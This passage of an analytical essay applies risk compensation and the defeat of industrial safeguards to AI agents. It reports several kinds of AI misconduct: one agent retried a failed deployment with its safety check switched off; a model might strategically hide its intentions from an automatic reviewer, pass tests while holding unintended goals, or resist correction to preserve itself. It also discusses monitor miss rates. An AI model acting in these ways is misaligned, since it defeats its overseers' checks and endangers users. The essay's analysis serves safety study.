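| 5% | 18 days | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 10% | 37 days | 9-fold | 10-fold |

If people defeat a safeguard 5% of the time, replacing it with one that is ten times as reliable hardly helps. Halving the time they defeat the original would help more, raising the risk reduction to 29-fold.

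The engineering effect is a 99% cut in accidents and the realised effect is a 94.05% cut, so accidents are almost six times as common as they would be if nobody defeated the safeguard. The feedback parameter f is misleading here because it is only −0.05, which makes the difference look negligible.

It would probably take years for the accident record to reveal that people were defeating the safeguard. With one demand a year, the plant has a 74% chance of going five years without an accident, compared with 95% if nobody defeats the safeguard.

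The true loss may be greater, because the formula assumes that demands are no more common while the safeguard is off. People often bypass interlocks during restarts and fault-finding, as operators did at Bayer's plant in West Virginia, and trouble is more likely at those times. If 30% of demands occur during the 5% of the time that the safeguard is off, it reduces risk only about threefold.

A second safeguard may also help less than expected. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands reduce risk 10,000-fold. If people defeat each one 5% of the time, independently, the reduction is about 280-fold. If they always defeat both together, for example to get through a restart, it is 20-fold. Hauge and Lundteigen similarly note that where designers accepted a less reliable safeguard because the plant had other layers of protection, frequent bypasses can undermine the reason for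 accepting it.

### Bypasses under IEC 61511

Some bypasses are necessary, for instance to test or repair a sensor without shutting down the plant. The process industry standard IEC 61511 sets conditions for them. It covers safety instrumented systems, in which a sensor detects a hazard and a controller responds by operating a device, such as a valve, to make the process safe. The first edition appeared in 2003 and the second in 2016. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a consolidated version.

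Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, quotes the main rules on bypasses:

- The process may continue only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute protection is in place and reduces the risk enough.
- Operators must know the maximum time allowed, and what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it.
- Every bypass needs authorisation, a visible indication that it is active, and an entry in a log.
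- Alarms and manual shutdown should keep working.

Substitute protection is often a person. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis, a consultancy that sells software for managing bypasses, says this person needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. The person also needs enough time to act. In the earlier example, a person who deals with nine out of ten demands while the safeguard is off would raise the risk reduction from 17-fold to 69-fold.

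Marszal takes the time limit for a bypass from the reliability calculation, which assumes a maximum time for a repair or test. A typical figure for repairs is 72 hours, which he traces to the wait from Friday evening to the Monday day shift. But a limit on each bypass doesn't limit the total. With no substitute protection, one 72-hour bypass a year cuts a 100-fold risk reduction to 55-fold, and one a month cuts it to about ninefold. A company therefore also needs an annual limit on total bypass time.

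Each bypass should also have a named owner who must end it or ask for more time, because otherwise each shift can leave it to the next. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American process safety organisation CCPS, recommends reassessing any bypass that lasts many hours, in case conditions have changed. Where a safeguard interferes with start-up, it suggests an automatic bypass with a timer that restores the protection. The timer would keep a forgotten bypass from outlasting the start-up.

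### Logs and audits

The first edition of the standard, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), already required companies to investigate any difference between how a safety system was expected to behave and how it did. The second edition, as Grone quotes it, specifically requires them to monitor how often each safety function has to act, and why. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates Hauge and Lundteigen's guidance and covers how to use operating data to revise failure rates and test intervals.

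The records are most useful if someone decides beforehand what would count as a warning. The table gives an illustrative set for one safeguard.

| Design assumption | What to record | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard has to act once in 30 years | Every activation and its cause | At the second activation within five years |
| It is out of action for no more than nine hours a year | Total hours of bypass | When the total passes nine hours |
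| A substitute protects the plant during a bypass | Every failure of the substitute | At the first failure |
| Nobody bypasses both safeguards against a hazard at once | Start and end of each bypass | At any overlap |
| Operators follow the restart procedure | What observers see during restarts | When more than one shift skips the same step |

A bypass log contains only the bypasses that people report. If the control system records bypasses automatically, an auditor can compare its record with the permits. Engineers can also use programming software to "force" a signal, for example by fixing a tank's level reading at 50% whatever the tank contains. The standard restricts this and requires an alarm or announcement, so auditors should check for forced signals too. A spare tongue in a door switch would appear in none of these records, but the standard also requires regular visual inspections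 for unauthorised changes, which could reveal one.

Auditors should expect to find people departing from procedures. Rasmussen points out that workers can stage a form of strike just by following all the rules, which shows how much normal work depends on departing from some of them. A list of violations is therefore a poor measure of drift. For each departure, the auditor has to ask which safety assumption it affects and whether the procedure was workable.

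What an audit finds also depends on where the auditor looks. The commander of the operation in Iraq regularly flew as a passenger in the helicopters and thought the radar crews were monitoring them well. He also flew F-16 fighters, and saw at briefings that the pilots received the helicopters' schedules. He assumed that every squadron received them, but the head of his F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them. The F-15 pilots did not have this information, which the commander might have discovered by attending one of their briefings.

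### Adaptation as something to control

Nancy Leveson's systems approach, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. An analyst using it works through four questions:

1. What must never happen? In Iraq, one answer was that nobody should fire at friendly aircraft.
2. Who or what is supposed to prevent it, at each level from the equipment up to senior management?
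3. What does each of them believe about the situation, and what feedback would correct a false belief?
4. Why did their control fail, or how could it?

Leveson and colleagues assume that people will adapt, and make managers responsible for checking that local changes have not gone beyond safe limits. Nobody was doing this well enough in Iraq. A reorganisation in 1991 had abolished the post responsible for coordinating the army's helicopters with the air force, without replacing it or updating the plan of operations. Experts flew with the new radar crew to show them how things were really done, but during the accident one was taking a break in the galley and another was napping.

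A standard reliability calculation would have missed most of this, because it combines the failure rates of parts with assumptions about testing, repair and demand, and nearly all the equipment in Iraq worked as intended. The fighters had new anti-jamming radios and the helicopters had older ones. The pilots could talk to each other only if the fighter pilots switched their radios to another mode, and their instructions did not tell them to do so for Black Hawks. Better radios would not have solved the problem unless someone had made sure the two kinds were compatible.

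STAMP doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, so it can't be used to judge whether bypassing a safety device for an hour matters more than missing a briefing. Almost any accident also looks like a failure of control in hindsight. Leveson helped to test her own model on a case that investigators had already studied for years. That test shows that STAMP can organise the evidence, but not that it would have given a warning.

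The two methods work better together. A STAMP analysis can identify what to monitor, such as whether every squadron receives the helicopter schedules, and reliability calculations can show how much a measured change matters. Rasmussen proposes a "live" risk analysis, in which a plant replaces the designers' guesses about human behaviour with data from its own operation. For the refinery heater, that would have meant changing the assumed demand rate from one in 30 years to one a year and recalculating the risk.

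## What human adaptation does and does not show about AI systems

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that engineers can learn only so much about AI from bridges, because a bridge doesn't look for ways around its own design. Planes, rockets and nuclear plants can be complicated and dangerous, but they never try to appear safer than they are. An AI system that plans ahead and has objectives its designers didn't intend might do so, because passing their tests could help it achieve those objectives. Carlsmith leaves open whether AI systems will do this in practice. He thinks the closest existing field is computer security, where engineers plan for attackers' strategies.

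Other researchers make a similar distinction. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the view that outcomes an optimizer brings about differ in kind from accidents, and that people are in an adversarial relationship with AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Complex systems are hard to control*, Jacob Steinhardt makes the milder claim that neural networks are complex systems that adapt, so controlling them raises difficulties that standard engineering methods don't address.

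Engineers have spent a century designing around drivers and machine operators, who are optimizers rather than passive parts. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to start from scratch. Drawing on Chernobyl, Challenger and other disasters, they argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and machines. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that AI safety researchers share many aims with aviation and nuclear engineers, such as reliability and resistance to attack.

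Sharing an aim doesn't guarantee that the same methods will work. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The record of how people adapt is useful for AI only where people and AI systems are alike.

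### Motive

A driver who crashes may be hurt or killed, which limits how much of a seat belt's protection drivers want to give up by driving less carefully. This probably helps explain why measurements on the road mostly show riskier driving offsetting only part of the belt's benefit. An AI system doesn't face this physical danger, so its developers can't rely on a wish to survive to keep it careful. If a system did try to preserve itself, that could work against its developers, for example by making it resist correction.

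AI systems also lack some of the motives that make people careless, such as wanting to get home early or impress a passenger. Their developers choose what to train them for, which road engineers can't do with drivers.

So far, the failures that AI developers describe look more like an operator defeating an interlock than a driver speeding up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on the company's log of mishaps with its own agents. In one, an agent's attempt to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness to complete the user's task, and said at the time that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that optimizing an agent to finish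 tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

If that is the motive, the best remedy for the defeat of machine guards, which is to provide a safe way of doing the job, should work for agents too. There is some evidence that it does. When OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused an action and explained why, the agent found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. But this remedy can't work for a system whose goal is what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

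In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) claims to have found something like risk homeostasis in AI systems. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many were told to behave ethically. In English, groups with more of these agents behaved less harmfully, but in Japanese they behaved more harmfully. The analogy with drivers is loose, because homeostasis predicts a return to the same level of risk, not opposite results in two languages, and a rise in harmful behaviour doesn't establish that the agents felt protected. The Japanese result also depended on which model Fukui used.

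### Ability

Carlsmith accepts that society already manages people with differing aims. A company that hires a contractor pays him, doesn't give him access to its bank account, and relies partly on the law to discourage theft. But the same precautions could fail if the contractor were much better at hacking or avoiding detection.

The evidence from factories is less reassuring than the example of the contractor. Operators are no cleverer than the engineers who design their machines, yet they took 12 minutes on average to defeat a guard and seldom needed a special tool. The factory evidence includes no cases of designers staying ahead of users far more capable than themselves.

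Developers can narrow the gap by building specialised systems, limiting what those systems can access, and using other AI systems to monitor them. But Carlsmith expects strong commercial incentives to favour more capable and more general systems. Ability is therefore one of the clearest reasons to doubt that success with people will carry over to AI systems.

### Speed of adaptation

Volvo drivers took two weeks or more to become careless with Pilot Assist, and bad habits in a plant can take years to form. An AI agent can try several ways to reach a goal in minutes, which leaves people much less time to notice a problem.

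A model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) stay fixed between updates can't drift over the years as a radar crew can. Most of its adaptation happens in training, before release, when developers can still test the result. They lose this advantage if they build systems that keep learning in use. They also have to repeat the tests for every new model, since it may respond differently.

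Training can also adapt a system to the test. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated, by testing each mutant and deleting those that were too fast. The organisms evolved to pass the test while still replicating quickly outside it. Ofria changed the test, and they evolved to pass the new one often enough to keep speeding up. The organisms had no plans or intelligence, so this kind of adaptation requires only selection by a test that measures the wrong thing.

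### Many drivers, one model

Drivers differ in how they respond to a safety device, but copies of an AI model share the same weights and so tend to respond alike. Suppose one driver in 100 would respond dangerously to a new device. About 100 of every 10,000 drivers would then do so, and a trial with 300 drivers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous response. Probably none of its 10,000 copies has it, but if one does, they all do. Testing 300 copies in the same situation reveals little more than testing one, so testers need to vary the situation.

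The average risk is the same in both cases, but the worst case is much worse with AI. However, a correction can reach every copy of an AI system at once, whereas no safety campaign has ever reached every driver.

### Learning from failures

When a bridge collapses, the harm is limited and engineers can build the next one better. Carlsmith compares a powerful AI system that seeks power against people's wishes to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, since both can become harder to stop as they spread. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* similarly argues that a mistake in a steam engine kills the driver at worst, while a mistake with an AI system much smarter than people could kill everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from it.

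Researchers still can't say exactly what f is for seat belts, even with tens of thousands of road deaths a year to study. They have no accident records from which to estimate f for a disaster that has never happened.

Developers can still learn from failures they stage themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the AI safety company Apollo Research looked for dangerous actions that an automatic reviewer would let through. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that developers can fix weaknesses they find, but such testing can't reveal a kind of attack that neither company thought of.

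### Inspection and retraining

AI developers have an advantage over road engineers because they can run identical copies of a model on the same task thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, and compare the copies' behavior. Road engineers can't observe the same driver on the same trip both with and without antilock brakes. Selective recruitment can't bias the developers' comparison, because the copies don't differ in character. Evans thought f could be found only after people had begun to use a measure, but developers could estimate it for an AI system before release and retrain the model if they dislike the result.

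All this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. Carlsmith mainly worries that a model with the wrong objectives might not. Examining the model's internal workings would help, but developers understand their models far less well than engineers understand bridges. Researchers are trying to improve that understanding, but companies don't have to wait for them before training larger models.

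### The climber argument

People around an AI system adapt too, and some philosophers think this could turn safety measures into a danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones. Their argument about AI has the same form:

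1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to the hard-to-believe conclusion that people should not make AI safer. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

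An optimist would reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that causing damage doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, the danger would sometimes get ahead. They respond in much the same way to people who would limit the damage, as a net would for the climber.

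A better objection is that the total harm matters more than the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the best example themselves, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first attack will then be the bigger one on the town. They reply that AI is less predictable, because an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one.

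The argument therefore depends on whether people learn from early failures. Suppose AI becomes more powerful over 20 years, and a failure would be survivable in the first ten years but catastrophic in the last ten. Suppose also that a safety measure reduces the chance of a failure each year from 50% to 10%.

| What people do after an early failure | Chance of catastrophe without the measure | Chance of catastrophe with the measure |
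|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 99.9% | 65% |
| Fix the problem for good | 0.1% | 23% |

The safety measure helps in the first row but does great harm in the second, because it hides the problem until a failure is catastrophic.

The second row has little historical support. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act, and NASA came to accept O-ring damage because the shuttle kept surviving it. But Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, which would be harder to ignore than a damaged O-ring.

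*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, takes the value of early failures seriously. It compares companies and governments to a thermostat. Warning signs prompt more safety effort, which reduces the warning signs and then the effort, so work that only removes warning signs may achieve little. This theory is as hard to test as Wilde's theory of drivers, for the same reason.

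A safeguard can both prevent harm and warn people of a problem. The refinery heater's safeguard prevented harm five times in five years, and each shutdown was a sign that something was wrong. A reviewer that blocks an agent's dangerous action and records it can provide the same kind of warning, as long as someone reads the record.

### Developers who take back the safety

The climber might also try a harder route because of the chalk. AI developers would do something similar if they used better safety methods to release more capable and riskier systems. People outside the company, like non-occupants, would then share the danger without choosing it.

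*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies competing to build risky AI. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* that a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but also lets companies accept more risk to outperform their rivals. This extra risk can cancel the whole benefit. Total risk can even rise, although Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions needed for this very unlikely to hold in practice.

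Competition isn't essential. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, models a single company. Let C be how capable or widely used its AI is, and S the amount of safety work done. The chance that the AI causes no catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth C + k to the company, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The company chooses C to maximise

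e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. The table sets k to 1 and compares a company that can raise C without limit with one that can't raise it above 3.

| Safety work S | C, no limit | Chance of survival, no limit | C, limit of 3 | Chance of survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
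| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

If a company can always gain by taking more risk, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because the added risk more than offsets the work. Similarly, if planes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once the company has nothing more to gain by taking risks, all further safety work reduces the danger.

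Trager and colleagues' model has a similar limit, beyond which extra performance costs too much to pursue. Both models imply that developers can offset a safety improvement by taking more risk only if concern about safety was holding them back. A small improvement may therefore do more good among reckless companies, which are already at their limit, than among fairly cautious ones.

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI companies were not holding back much. Trammell agreed that this was probably true in 2024 but thought there was a good chance it would change. The models also assume that companies weigh safety against performance efficiently, and Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures that way. None of this measures how much real companies compensate. To find out, someone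 would have to record which capabilities a company was withholding for safety reasons and see which it released after a safety improvement.

### Users who approve by habit

The evidence about users is better. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and in August that they approved 97%.

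A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic notes that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, but people can dislike a plan without thinking it dangerous. An experiment gives much stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

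Either habitual approval or tiredness would explain this fall. Some of it may also come from a change in who was answering the later requests, because people who click quickly see more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Even so, 13.6% would be a good result only if that difference in motivation were very large.

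Many users arrange not to be asked for permission. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had set up a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. This is a bypass rather than a defeat, because users are entitled to do it, but often nothing replaces the check. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often. A less worrying interpretation is that some of them may have stopped checking every step and started watching the work as a whole.

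Both companies responded by having another AI model review actions in the user's place. At OpenAI, this cut the number of times an agent stopped for human approval by a factor of about 200. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, so some dangerous commands are evidently hard for both to recognize.

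Users may offset part of this benefit by letting agents do more. In the experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past people and 116 got past the reviewer, an engineering effect of 87%. Anthropic says that business customers using automatic review propose about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands rose by the same proportion, the realised effect would be 84%, and f would be about −0.04. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit.

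That estimate depends on the testers being typical. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%. If careful users would catch half of such actions, three times as many attempts would cancel the reviewer's benefit. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that automatic review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because the model's request may look harmless.

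Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment suggests that they will do this better if the agent hasn't already asked them to approve 50 trivial commands.
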